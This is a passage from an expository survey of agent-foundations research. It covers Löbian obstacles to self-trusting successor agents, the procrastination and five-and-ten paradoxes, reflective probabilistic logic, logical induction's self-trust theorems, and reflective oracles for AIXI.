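He called this an arbitrary Cartesian boundary, with more mathematical trust on one side than on the other. AIXI has a similar boundary between the agent and its world. Yudkowsky later used the term "naturalistic principle" for the requirement that an agent's reasoning have no such boundary, but he still thought quining approaches were worth exploring.

Fallenstein had a different worry, that an agent wanting a successor better than itself seemed to limit that successor badly by forbidding anything the parent wouldn't do. For example, a parent that never opens the roof vents in winter would reject a successor that had discovered when it is safe to open them. `AI_Q2` avoids the simplest form of this objection because it compares the successor with any version of itself, including much more powerful ones. Fallenstein conceded that if the versions approached a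 perfect maximiser of expected utility as $n$ grew, the method might still produce a series of improving agents, but had little confidence in either intuition.

Dai replied to Yudkowsky that updateless decision theory already contains a quining solution. In UDT1.1, the version he had in mind, the agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to actions rather than an action for the present moment, on the understanding that every copy of it will follow the same mapping. If the greenhouse agent can observe "cold" or "warm" and respond with "heat" or "vent", there are four mappings. For each one, the agent assumes that it implements that mapping and proves how much utility results. It then picks the best. The assumption also covers the agent's copies and any program provably equivalent to it, wherever they are. So the agent doesn't need a separate proof that its copy's reasoning is sound, and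 it treats a copy made of transistors the same way as a rewrite of itself.

Yudkowsky answered that in many kinds of system, a parent can trust a child if it knows exactly what the child will do in every relevant situation. But he cared about the problem of a parent building a child with more memory and a faster processor. He argued that the child can't be smarter than the parent if the parent can work out all the child's actions in advance.

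Another commenter disagreed and offered a version of the game with time limits. In round $n$ the program on offer arrives in encrypted form, and the key takes longer to compute in each round. The time limit grows with it:

$$T(n)=C_0+C_1\,T_f(n),$$

where $T_f(n)$ is the time that the fastest method needs to compute the key. Take $C_0=10$ seconds and $C_1=2$. If the key takes 5 seconds in the first round and 500,000 seconds in the hundredth, the limits are 20 seconds and about eleven and a half days. In its 20 seconds the first program has no hope of working out how its hundredth successor will move. A quining solution still works: decrypt the next program, spend nearly all the remaining time trying to prove it equivalent to the present one, and double down if a proof turns up.

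This is a good counterexample to the claim that a parent must be able to compute its child's moves to trust them. It is less impressive as a model of self-improvement, because the child runs the parent's algorithm unchanged, only with more time.

In 2013 Yudkowsky restated his demand as the "Vingean principle", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who held that an author can't fully predict a character smarter than the author. Under this principle, the child's particular actions and sensor readings should appear in the parent's reasoning only inside general statements such as "for every action". He argued that a parent that can check about a million cases one by one can cover only 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million, and those bits have to describe the child's sensor readings, its actions and the state of the world together.

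He judged that `AI_Q2` satisfies the Vingean principle but violates the naturalistic one, and that UDT1.1 violates the Vingean principle. The problem became a standard part of MIRI's programme. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list "Vingean reflection" with world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty under the heading of highly reliable agent designs.

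### Putting the button off forever

The parent lacks only one principle, but writing that principle in by hand can go wrong. Fallenstein and Soares showed this in their 2014 paper on embedded agents, using the procrastination paradox as their example.

An agent has to make sure that someone presses a button. It gets a utility of 1 if this ever happens, however late, and 0 if it never does. Each day the agent can press the button or leave it for the next day's version of itself. It may do either only if it can prove that a press will follow, and when both options pass this test, it prefers to wait. Its theory $T$ includes the principle that whatever $T$ proves is true. On Monday it reasons as follows:

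1. If I wait, Tuesday's version will find an acceptable action, because pressing the button is always acceptable.
2. It will act only on a proof in $T$ that its action leads to a press.
3. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
4. So if I wait, a press will follow.

The agent waits. On Tuesday it reasons the same way about Wednesday, so it never presses the button. The error is in the third step, which Löb's theorem rules out for any consistent theory. The agent can go wrong by following a natural, sensible-looking argument, without first deriving an obvious contradiction such as $0=1$.

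The shrinking ladder doesn't have this fault. An agent that reasons in $PA(7)$ can put off pressing the button at most seven times, because the version in $PA(0)$ can't prove that its successor will press it and has to press it itself. The paradox also shows why the ladder must have a bottom. Suppose a program could generate an endless sequence of true theories, each including the principle that whatever the next one proves is true. Agents using these theories in turn would put off pressing the button forever, each with a proof that it would be pressed later, so the supposedly true theories would have proved something false.

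Agents can have an endless line of successors if they settle for less trust. To approve a successor in the greenhouse, a parent only needs to know that the successor's theory is consistent. If the greenhouse ever froze, a calculation in the successor's theory would prove it, so a theory that also proved the greenhouse would never freeze would be inconsistent. Consistency is therefore enough for goals of the form "this never happens", at least in a world that the theory describes completely. It isn't enough for the button, because a consistent theory can prove that a press will come some day when none ever does.

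There are infinite sequences of theories in which each proves the next one consistent. To build one, let $T_n$ be PA plus the statement "if the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then $T_{n+1}$ is consistent". $T_n$ can check $n$ by calculation. If set theory is consistent, the check succeeds, $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, and all the theories are in fact consistent. This overcomes the obstacle for goals like the greenhouse's, but it is hard to see why an agent's trust in its descendants should depend on checking numbers one at a time for a contradiction in set theory.

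### Five dollars or ten

A proof-based agent can also come to grief without any successor, simply because it knows its own code. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent searches for a proof of a statement that gives the payoff of each choice, and takes the bill with the higher payoff in the first such statement it proves. If $A$ is the agent's choice and $U$ is the payoff, one possible statement is

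$$S:\quad (A=5\to U=5)\ \text{and}\ (A=10\to U=0).$$

If the search finds a proof of $S$ first, the agent takes the five dollars. The first half of $S$ is true because taking five dollars yields five dollars. The second half is also true because the agent didn't take the ten, and in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent proves $S$, then $S$ is true. The agent's theory includes its code, so this argument can be formalized in the theory, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of $S$.

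The agent acts on that proof and takes the worse option. It has made no logical mistake, and it will never see evidence against $S$, because $S$ is true. But the agent needed to know what it would get if it took the ten, and the second half of $S$ is wrong only as an answer to that question. It is a material conditional, the "if" of ordinary logic, which doesn't show what would happen if the agent took an option that it won't take.

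Which proof the agent finds first depends on the order of its search. In a world this simple, the correct payoffs can be proved in a few lines, so a search that tries short proofs first would probably find that proof before the misleading one. In a complicated world, it might find the misleading one first. UDT1.1 is vulnerable to the same problem if it uses a proof system, because it reasons from the assumption that it implements each mapping, including those it will reject.

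One remedy, known as playing chicken with the universe, is a rule that comes before all the agent's others. If the agent proves that it won't take some option, it takes that option immediately. If the agent's theory is consistent, it can't contain such a proof, because the agent would find the proof and make its conclusion false. The theory also can't contain a proof of $S$ that leads the agent to take the five dollars, since it could then prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. This works if the agent's preliminary search goes far enough to find the proof about the ten. If the theory ever turns out to be inconsistent, the agent will do whatever it has just proved it won't do. A contributor to the discussion of Fallenstein's post couldn't see how to apply the rule to an agent that gives mathematical statements probabilities.

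### Tiling without proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their agents to deterministic worlds that the agents only partly know. They described their extension to uncertain worlds and expected utility as "very crude," and they left open what basic rule a self-modifying agent should use to make decisions in such worlds.

Some later work on tiling starts from that open problem and sets aside the Löbian obstacle. One researcher said in a forum discussion that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed likely to be strong enough and their solutions looked much less suspicious. Löb's theorem still prevents an agent that insists on proof from approving an equal. A probabilistic agent instead needs to expect that its future self will choose well by the agent's present standards, so that it has no reason to interfere.

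*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines how accurate that expectation has to be. A tiling result from 2025 assumed, in effect, that the agent makes no error about which action its future self will find best. The paper allows an error of up to $\varepsilon$, measured in expected utility. The derivation uses this assumption only once, and the other steps are exact equalities, so the error does not grow. If the error is at most 0.02 units of utility, the agent cannot expect any self-modification to beat leaving itself unchanged by more than 0.02 units.

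The agent may still modify itself for those 0.02 units, so the error has to shrink to zero as it learns. The bound also has to hold uniformly over all the observations that self-modifications could lead to. This is difficult to guarantee because an agent has little evidence about how it will choose after a modification it has never made.

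## A reasoner with probabilities about its own probabilities

An agent that expects its future self to choose well, but can't prove it, must have probabilities about its own later probabilities. Self-reference can make an agent's probabilities about its own probabilities contradictory, even when they concern only its present ones.

Suppose a reasoner gives a probability $P(\varphi)$ to every sentence $\varphi$ of a mathematical language that has a symbol for $P$ itself. The probabilities obey the usual laws, so theorems get probability 1 and provably equivalent sentences get equal probabilities. The method behind the quine produces a sentence $G$ that means "my probability is below 1":

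$$G\leftrightarrow P(G)<1.$$

Suppose also that the reasoner knows its probabilities exactly, so that if $P(\varphi)=0.7$, it is certain that $P(\varphi)=0.7$. Then $P(G)$ has no possible value. If $P(G)$ were below 1, the reasoner would be certain that it was below 1, which is what $G$ means, so $P(G)$ would have to be 1. If $P(G)$ were 1, the reasoner would be certain that it was 1 and therefore that $G$ was false, so $P(G)$ would have to be 0.

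In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski found the same problem with truth. No consistent, sufficiently expressive language can define which of its own sentences are true, because it could then express "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reprints a passage on the usual responses. One is to discuss a language's truths only in a second, richer language. Another is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false, but then the language can't express which sentences these are, and many harmless statements about self-reference lose their truth values too.

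### Knowing a probability to any precision

The passage comes from *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), in which Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can contain its own probability function even though it can't contain its own truth predicate. They replaced exact self-knowledge with a reflection principle. For every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

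$$a<P(\varphi)<b\;\Rightarrow\;P\big(a<P(\varphi)<b\big)=1.$$

If $P(\varphi)=0.7$, the reasoner is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but needn't be certain that it is exactly 0.7. The first half of the principle needs strict inequalities. A comment on *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* quotes it with $\le$ instead of $<$, which makes the principle contradictory. With $a=b=0.7$, the reasoner would have to be certain that its probability was both above and below 0.7.

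Under the correct principle, $P(G)$ still can't be any number below 1, for the same reason as before, but it can be 1. The reasoner is then certain that $P(G)$ is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on for every rational number below 1. Since it is certain of $G$, it is also certain that $P(G)$ is below 1. No ordinary number meets all these conditions, but some ordinary number meets any finite set of them, and a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many. The reasoner's beliefs are therefore consistent, but its belief in $G$ is false because $P(G)$ is exactly 1.

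Christiano and his co-authors argued that we lose very little by adopting the principle, since we have to treat most meaningful claims as uncertain anyway. This argument fits the sentence "my probability is below 0.5". If its probability were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that the sentence was true, and if it were above 0.5, certain that it was false. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be 0.5. The argument fits $G$ less well, because the reasoner isn't uncertain about $G$ at all.

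The proof that such a $P$ exists uses a fixed-point theorem. Take any assignment $Q$ that obeys the laws of probability and is certain of the axioms. Call another such assignment $R$ suitable for $Q$ if it describes $Q$ correctly, so that whenever $a<Q(\varphi)<b$, $R$ is certain of the sentence "$a<P(\varphi)<b$". The argument needs three facts:

1. Every $Q$ has a suitable $R$. To get one, interpret the symbol $P$ as $Q$ and give probability 1 to every sentence that is then true.
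2. A weighted average of two suitable assignments is also suitable.
3. If a sequence of $Q$s converges, and a suitable $R$ for each of them converges too, the limit of the $R$s is suitable for the limit of the $Q$s.

The third fact depends on the open intervals. If the limit of $Q(\varphi)$ lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, so do all values close enough to the limit. Exact self-knowledge lacks this property, because the values 0.69, 0.699, 0.6999 and so on approach 0.7 without equaling it. Since the possible assignments also form a compact, convex set, an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some $Q$ is suitable for itself, and so is correct about its own probabilities to any finite precision.

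The proof shows that this assignment exists but not how to find it. Like any consistent assignment for so rich a theory, it isn't computable. Its authors acknowledged that they had proved only existence, and regarded the work as very preliminary.

The principle also leaves some probabilities undetermined. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a post from 2014, came from an attempt to prove a version of Löb's theorem for the sentence "this sentence is probably true". The ordinary theorem implies that a sentence meaning "this sentence is provable" is provable. Let $H$ mean "my probability is above 0.5". If $P(H)$ is above 0.5, the principle makes the reasoner certain of $H$, so $P(H)=1$. If it is below 0.5, the reasoner is certain that $H$ is false, so $P(H)=0$. Both values are consistent, and so is 0.5, so the principle alone doesn't force the reasoner to believe $H$, even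 though Löb's theorem would lead one to expect that it does.

A rival approach doesn't require every sentence to have a definite probability. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to express self-referential probability*, adapts a method that the philosopher Saul Kripke developed for truth. For some sentences, the theory may imply only that the probability is at least 0 and at most 1. She also argues that principles about self-knowledge should use a truth predicate, so that "if $\varphi$, then ..." becomes "if '$\varphi$' is true, then ...". A paradoxical sentence is neither true nor false in this setting, so the principle doesn't apply to it. But a reasoner with only the bounds 0 and 1 for a sentence has no number to use in a bet on it.

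### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that revises its probabilities every day. A program can compute these probabilities because they may be inconsistent on any particular day and become fully consistent only in the limit.

"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price in a market. A share in a sentence $\varphi$ is worth one dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day $n$, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Each day a trader submits a rule for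 how many shares to buy or sell at every possible set of prices.

Suppose the price of "$1+1=2$" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most five dollars. Every share is now certain to be worth a dollar, so after 1,000 days the trader is 500 dollars ahead and still gaining. Such a trader exploits the market. In general, let $T_i$ be a trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, and let $\mathbb{W}$ be any assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the theorems published by day $n$. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

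$$\Big\{\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big):\ n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ fits the theorems of day }n\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. The possible losses are bounded and the possible gains are not.

A trader can profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares in $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten in $\psi$ at 30 cents, for five dollars in all, and the deductive process then publishes "$\varphi$ or $\psi$". At least ten of the shares must be worth a dollar each, so the trader is at least five dollars ahead whichever sentence is true. Inconsistent probabilities make trades like this possible, and a trader who kept making them would exploit the market.

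A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. The criterion weakens the requirement, used in an old argument for the laws of probability, that a rational person never accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. That requirement is too strong, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the person doesn't can guarantee a profit.

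Their algorithm has three parts. The first, Budgeter, scales down a trader's bets so that the trader can't lose more than a fixed amount. The second, TradingFirm, adds up the bets of the first $n$ traders on day $n$ from a list of all polynomial-time traders, with less weight for traders later in the list. The third, MarketMaker, searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true. The combined trader's total gain is then at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots=1$ dollar. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader would exploit it too, so no trader on the list can.

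An inductor can learn facts long before it could check them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and running the program on the input $n$ takes far longer than $n$ days. A trader could profit by buying the sentence "on input $n$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" whenever its price was low, so for large enough $n$ the inductor must give the sentence a probability close to 1 by day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the others.

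### How the inductor refers to itself

The inductor's prices are also the outputs of a program, so it can learn about them in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the underlying theory can represent computable functions, as Peano arithmetic can. This means that each computable function $f$ has a formula $\gamma_f(n,y)$ such that, when $y=f(n)$, the theory proves that $y$ is the only value that satisfies $\gamma_f$ for $n$. The algorithm that sets the prices is a computable function, so some formula expresses "the price of $\varphi$ on day $n$". Writing this formula requires only the algorithm's text, even if the price takes a long time to compute.

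The language therefore contains the self-description from the start, as in a quine, but the inductor has no special access to it. To the inductor, every basic sentence might as well be a number, and the deductive process only gives it facts such as "92305 or 19666 is true, and 8517 is false". It has to learn from these facts which sentences concern its own prices, much as the gauguine had to find out which description fitted it.

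This is why the introspection theorem applies to sequences of sentences rather than to individual ones. Let $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ be a sequence that a program can list efficiently, and let $P_n$ be the prices on day $n$. For any interval from $a$ to $b$ and any efficiently computable margins $\delta_n$ that shrink to zero, there are errors $\varepsilon_n$, also shrinking to zero, such that

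$$a+\delta_n<P_n(\varphi_n)<b-\delta_n\;\Rightarrow\;P_n\big(a<P_n(\varphi_n)<b\big)>1-\varepsilon_n,$$

and if $P_n(\varphi_n)$ lies outside the interval by more than $\delta_n$, the probability on the right is below $\varepsilon_n$. If the margin is 0.01 and the price is 0.73, the inductor is nearly certain that the price is between 0.7 and 0.8. If the price is 0.705, the theorem guarantees nothing. Like the reflection principle, it stops short of exact knowledge.

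### "My price today is below 0.5"

A sentence about the price at the very edge of such a margin looks like the place where the inductor should fail. For each day $n$, let

$$\chi_n\leftrightarrow P_n(\chi_n)<0.5.$$

Each share of $\chi_n$ is worth a dollar if the price on day $n$ is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. A trader who bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would always profit, so no price would stop it from trading.

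The inductor avoids this problem because its traders must follow continuous rules, so a tiny change in a price can change their orders only slightly. A trader that switches from buying to selling as the price changes must therefore do neither at some price in between. Suppose a trader orders $1000\,(0.5-p)$ shares when the price is $p$ dollars. It buys ten shares at 49 cents, sells ten at 51 cents, and does nothing at 50 cents. If this were the only trader, MarketMaker would need to set a price on day 10 that let the trader gain at most $2^{-10}$ dollars, or about a tenth of a cent. Any price within about two millionths of a dollar of 50 cents would work.

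For the same reason, the price can't settle at any other value. If it stayed at 40 cents, a trader could buy each day's $\chi_n$, wait until the deductive process had computed that day's price, and gain 60 cents a share; if it stayed at 60 cents, a trader could gain as much by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that $P_n(\chi_n)$ converges to 0.5, and that with any other rational threshold $p$ between 0 and 1 it converges to $p$.

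Each $\chi_n$ still has a definite truth value. The price on day $n$ might be 0.4999999, which makes $\chi_n$ true, or 0.5000001, which makes it false. No efficient trader can exploit such a small difference without limit. Over time, the fraction of days on which the sentence is true keeps returning arbitrarily close to one half. After each day, the inductor can eventually work out what its price was and so determine whether that day's sentence was true. Wentworth's machine could answer a similar question only by tossing a fair coin. The inductor doesn't toss a coin, but on the day itself an efficient observer can predict the answer no better than it could predict a fair coin toss.

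Garrabrant and colleagues argue that a market with accurate beliefs about itself needs something like continuity, because $\chi_n$ otherwise has no equilibrium price. MarketMaker's prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies only to continuous functions, so continuity plays the same role here as the open intervals did in 2013.

### Trusting tomorrow's prices

For an agent that intends to keep thinking, beliefs about its later probabilities are more useful. The probability a logical inductor gives a sentence today is approximately the probability it expects to give it on a later day. Suppose it gives a sentence a probability of 0.3 today and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that this will be 0.95 tomorrow. Tomorrow's probability must then average about 0.14 in the other cases, since $0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.1375=0.3$.

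A reasoner can meet this condition without trusting its future beliefs, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a later account of logical induction, points out. It might give $\varphi$ a probability of 0.5 today and expect that tomorrow it will be certain of $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is false, and certain of its negation if $\varphi$ is true. Tomorrow's expected probability is also 0.5, so the averages match, but the reasoner would do better to believe the opposite of whatever it will conclude.

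The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give $\varphi$ a probability above $p$, it now gives $\varphi$ a probability of at least about $p$, even if it currently considers $\varphi$ unlikely. In full, for a later day $f(n)$ and efficiently computable margins $\delta_n$,

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\big]\;\gtrsim\;p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\big[I_n\big].$$

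$\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day $n$, and $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. The indicator $I_n$ is 0 if the later price is at most $p_n$, 1 if it is above $p_n+\delta_n$, and rises steadily in between. The symbol $\gtrsim$ allows an error that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. With $p_n=0.9$ and an expected indicator of 0.2, the left side must be at least about 0.18, so by the inductor's estimate $\varphi_n$ must be true in at least about nine tenths of the cases where the later price is high.

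The theorem uses a gradual indicator because of the paradoxical sentences. Suppose $\varphi_n$ means "my price on day $f(n)$ will be below 0.5". If the inductor supposes that the later price will be 0.5 or more, it should conclude that $\varphi_n$ is false, not that it is at least 50 per cent likely, and the theorem allows this. If the inductor supposes only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives $\varphi_n$ a probability of about one half. It can therefore trust its later judgement in general and still recognise the cases in which a paradox will mislead it.

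None of this contradicts Löb's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove. The inductor's trust is instead a relation that it learns between its expectations and satisfies only approximately.

An inductor also learns to trust the theory itself. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, an inductor over a consistent theory eventually becomes nearly certain, by day $n$, that the theory has no proof of a contradiction in $f(n)$ or fewer symbols. An inductor over Peano arithmetic can even learn this about set theory, if set theory is consistent. But the probability it gives to "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 1, because Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute that sentence. No other computable method can fully remove this kind of doubt. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof that no computable reasoner whose beliefs are consistent in the limit can become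 certain of every true statement of the form "for every number, ..." just by seeing all its instances.

### What an agent would still need

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences but doesn't choose anything, including what to compute. Someone interested in one conjecture can't direct it to related sentences, because it spreads its computation over every pattern a trader might find.

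To compare actions, an agent also needs sensible beliefs about what would follow from actions it won't take. The agent that took five dollars over ten failed because it lacked them. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's last theorem. In 1993 a mathematician could say what would follow if the theorem were false, but once it was proved, ordinary logic allowed anything to follow from that assumption. Before a proof arrives, an inductor's conditional probabilities may well be reasonable, but Garrabrant and colleagues could guarantee nothing about them. A deterministic agent with known code is in the same position. As it learns more about what it will do, the probability of every other action gets closer to zero, and its beliefs about what would follow from those actions have to make less sense.

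The theorems also give no useful time bounds. MarketMaker finds prices by brute force, and to test one set of prices for 100 sentences it may have to check $2^{100}$ combinations of true and false, which is more than $10^{30}$. A better search could reduce the number of checks, but no computable rule can bound how long the prices of theorems take to approach a dollar. Suppose such a rule gave a day after which the price of any theorem stays above 99 cents, and similarly for every higher price below a dollar. The price of a sentence that the theory can't prove has a limit below a dollar, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. One could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by waiting for either a proof or a missed deadline, but no program can decide that, so the rule can't exist.

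The criterion also guarantees nothing at a particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days leaves a logical inductor a logical inductor. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with random numbers and every theorem would still hold. This is a serious objection to using the theorems as assurances about a real system, which will run for only finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Solomonoff's predictor, which is also unusable but inspired practical methods that combine the predictions of many experts. They leave it as an empirical question whether a version that needs less computation, with a small set of simple traders and a limited subject, would work well in practice.

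Christiano's later work suggests a form of self-trust that doesn't depend on a market. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies heuristic estimators, algorithms that estimate a quantity from informal arguments and revise the estimate when they receive new ones. Suppose an argument shows only that a second argument exists, and that the second would make the estimator raise its estimate of $X$. An estimator that trusted itself would raise its estimate without seeing the second argument. The paper suggests that Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the estimator would treat the existence of the second argument as a reason to believe that $X$ is large, and other reasons could outweigh it. It wouldn't need to assign high probability to "if the second argument makes my estimate large, then $X$ is large", the kind of statement that causes trouble for a proof system. This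 makes self-trust plausible, but doesn't prove that an estimator with this property exists.

The recent work on tiling requires a uniform bound on an agent's errors about its future choices, and neither of these results supplies one. The self-trust theorem covers only sequences of sentences that a program can list efficiently, and its error term makes it uninformative about events whose probability shrinks to zero. The theorem therefore allows an inductor that has nearly ruled out a modification to be badly wrong about how it would reason after that modification.

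## An oracle that lets AIXI reason about agents like itself

Unlike a logical inductor, AIXI chooses actions, but its hypotheses leave out any second AIXI. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses a small game to show why simply adding one doesn't help.

Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player believes that the other follows one of the policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_\infty$, where $\pi_t$ cooperates until step $t$ or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player with these beliefs should cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This policy is also on the list, whatever weights the player initially gave the policies.

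With the old list of policies, neither player had any reason to cooperate again once both had defected. That changes if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The opponent might now be playing tit-for-tat, in which case an offer to cooperate would restore cooperation. The offer loses a point or two and could gain nearly 200 points over the next 100 rounds. So the best policy may return to cooperation after both players have defected, which no policy on the list does unprompted. Adding that policy raises the same problem again. Listing every possible policy doesn't help either, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many.

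The players need a fixed point, which is a class of policies that contains the best policies for agents whose beliefs range over that class.

### Why simulation fails

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose each player is a deterministic program with unlimited time and the other's source code, which the recursion theorem allows. If each simulates the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever moves. No other method can let both players predict each other, because if the second predicts that the first will show heads, it shows tails, and if the first predicts that, it switches to tails too.

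Solomonoff's predictor has a similar problem even without an opponent. Some of its hypotheses are programs that run forever without producing their next bit. To avoid waiting for them, it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program will finish. But a halting oracle works only on programs that don't consult one, so it doesn't work on the predictor itself.

### Questions that the oracle may answer at random

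Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle that can answer questions about machines that consult it. The machines can toss coins, and the oracle answers 0 or 1, sometimes at random. A query consists of a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a rational number $p$, and it means roughly "does $T$ output 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$?" An oracle $O$ is reflective if, for every query,

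$$P(T^O(x)=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1,$$
$$P(T^O(x)=0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0.$$

$T^O$ is the machine $T$ running with access to $O$. When neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. If $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, the oracle must answer 1 at $p=0.29$ and 0 at $p=0.31$, but may answer either way at exactly 0.3. If $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may answer either way at every $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter definition requires one threshold in that range, with the oracle answering 1 below it and 0 above it, as though $T$ always finished.

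Let $D$ be a machine that asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite:

$$D^O() = 1-O(D,0.5).$$

$D$ gets its own text from the recursion theorem and has no other input. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that $D$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below 0.5, $D$ would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, and $q$ would be 1. If $q$ were above 0.5, $D$ would output 0 more than half the time, and $q$ would have to be 0. So $q$ must be 0.5. $D$ then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the threshold in the query, so the oracle may answer at random.

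The coin needn't be fair. If $D$ queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.3 instead, the only consistent oracle returns 1 with probability 0.7, and $D$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle randomizes each call independently, so $D$ can't use one call to predict the result of the next. Wentworth's machine could also avoid its paradox by tossing a coin, but it had no way to find the right probability, which the oracle supplies.

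### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists by imagining two infinite tables. The first gives each machine a probability of outputting 1. The second gives each query a probability that the oracle answers 1. Any pair of tables can be revised as follows:

1. For each query, compare the machine's probability in the first table with $p$. Enter 1 in the second table if it is higher and 0 if it is lower. If the two are equal, any entry is allowed.
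2. For each machine, look one step ahead. If it halts with output 1 or 0, enter that number in the first table. If it takes an ordinary step, enter the old probability of the machine in its next state. If it tosses a coin or consults the oracle, enter the average over the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's probability or by the old entry in the second table.

If some revision leaves both tables unchanged, the second table describes a reflective oracle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Christiano and his co-authors had used in 2013 for probabilities about probabilities, guarantees that such a pair of tables exists. The theorem applies only because the first step allows a free choice. Without that choice, an entry would have to jump between 0 and 1 as a machine's probability crossed $p$.

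This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein gave a method in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Their program lists all the queries, and at stage $k$ it gives each of the first $k$ queries a probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. At stage 5, for example, five queries with 33 possible values each give about 39 million combinations. The program runs the machines in the queries for $k$ steps and checks whether its answers violate either condition. If they pass, it refines them slightly at the next stage, and if no refinement passes, it backtracks. Since each stage has only finitely many options and the earlier proof shows that some oracle exists, the program backtracks to any given stage only finitely often. Its answer to each query therefore converges, so this oracle is limit-computable.

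Such an oracle can't be used to decide whether programs halt. If it could, a machine could calculate the exact odds of the oracle's answer about itself, instead of receiving one random answer, and then do the opposite with certainty, so no oracle could be consistent with that machine.

### Building the predictor and the agent

*Multibit reflective oracles* gives the simplest version of a Solomonoff prior for machines with an oracle, which is to draw a machine at random and run it. The problem is again that some machines stop producing bits. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, solve it by replacing each machine $M$ with a machine $N$ that almost surely finishes. $N$ tosses a fair coin instead of running $M$. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer to "does $M$ output 1 with probability above 0.5?" (1 for yes, 0 for no). On tails,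 it moves the threshold to 0.75 if the answer is 1 or 0.25 if it is 0, and tosses again. If $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise outputs 0, the answer at 0.5 is 0, at 0.25 it is 1, and the next two answers are 0. $N$ therefore outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{32}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots=0.3$, the same as $M$. If $M$ sometimes runs forever, $N$ divides the missing probability between 0 and 1.

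To predict the next bit, their predictor draws one of these machines, calculates the probability that it would have produced the data so far, and keeps it with that probability. Otherwise it draws again. Once the predictor keeps a machine, it outputs that machine's next bit. Two machines that start with equal weight and assign probabilities of 0.09 and 0.25 to the data are therefore kept in the ratio 9 to 25, as Bayes' rule requires.

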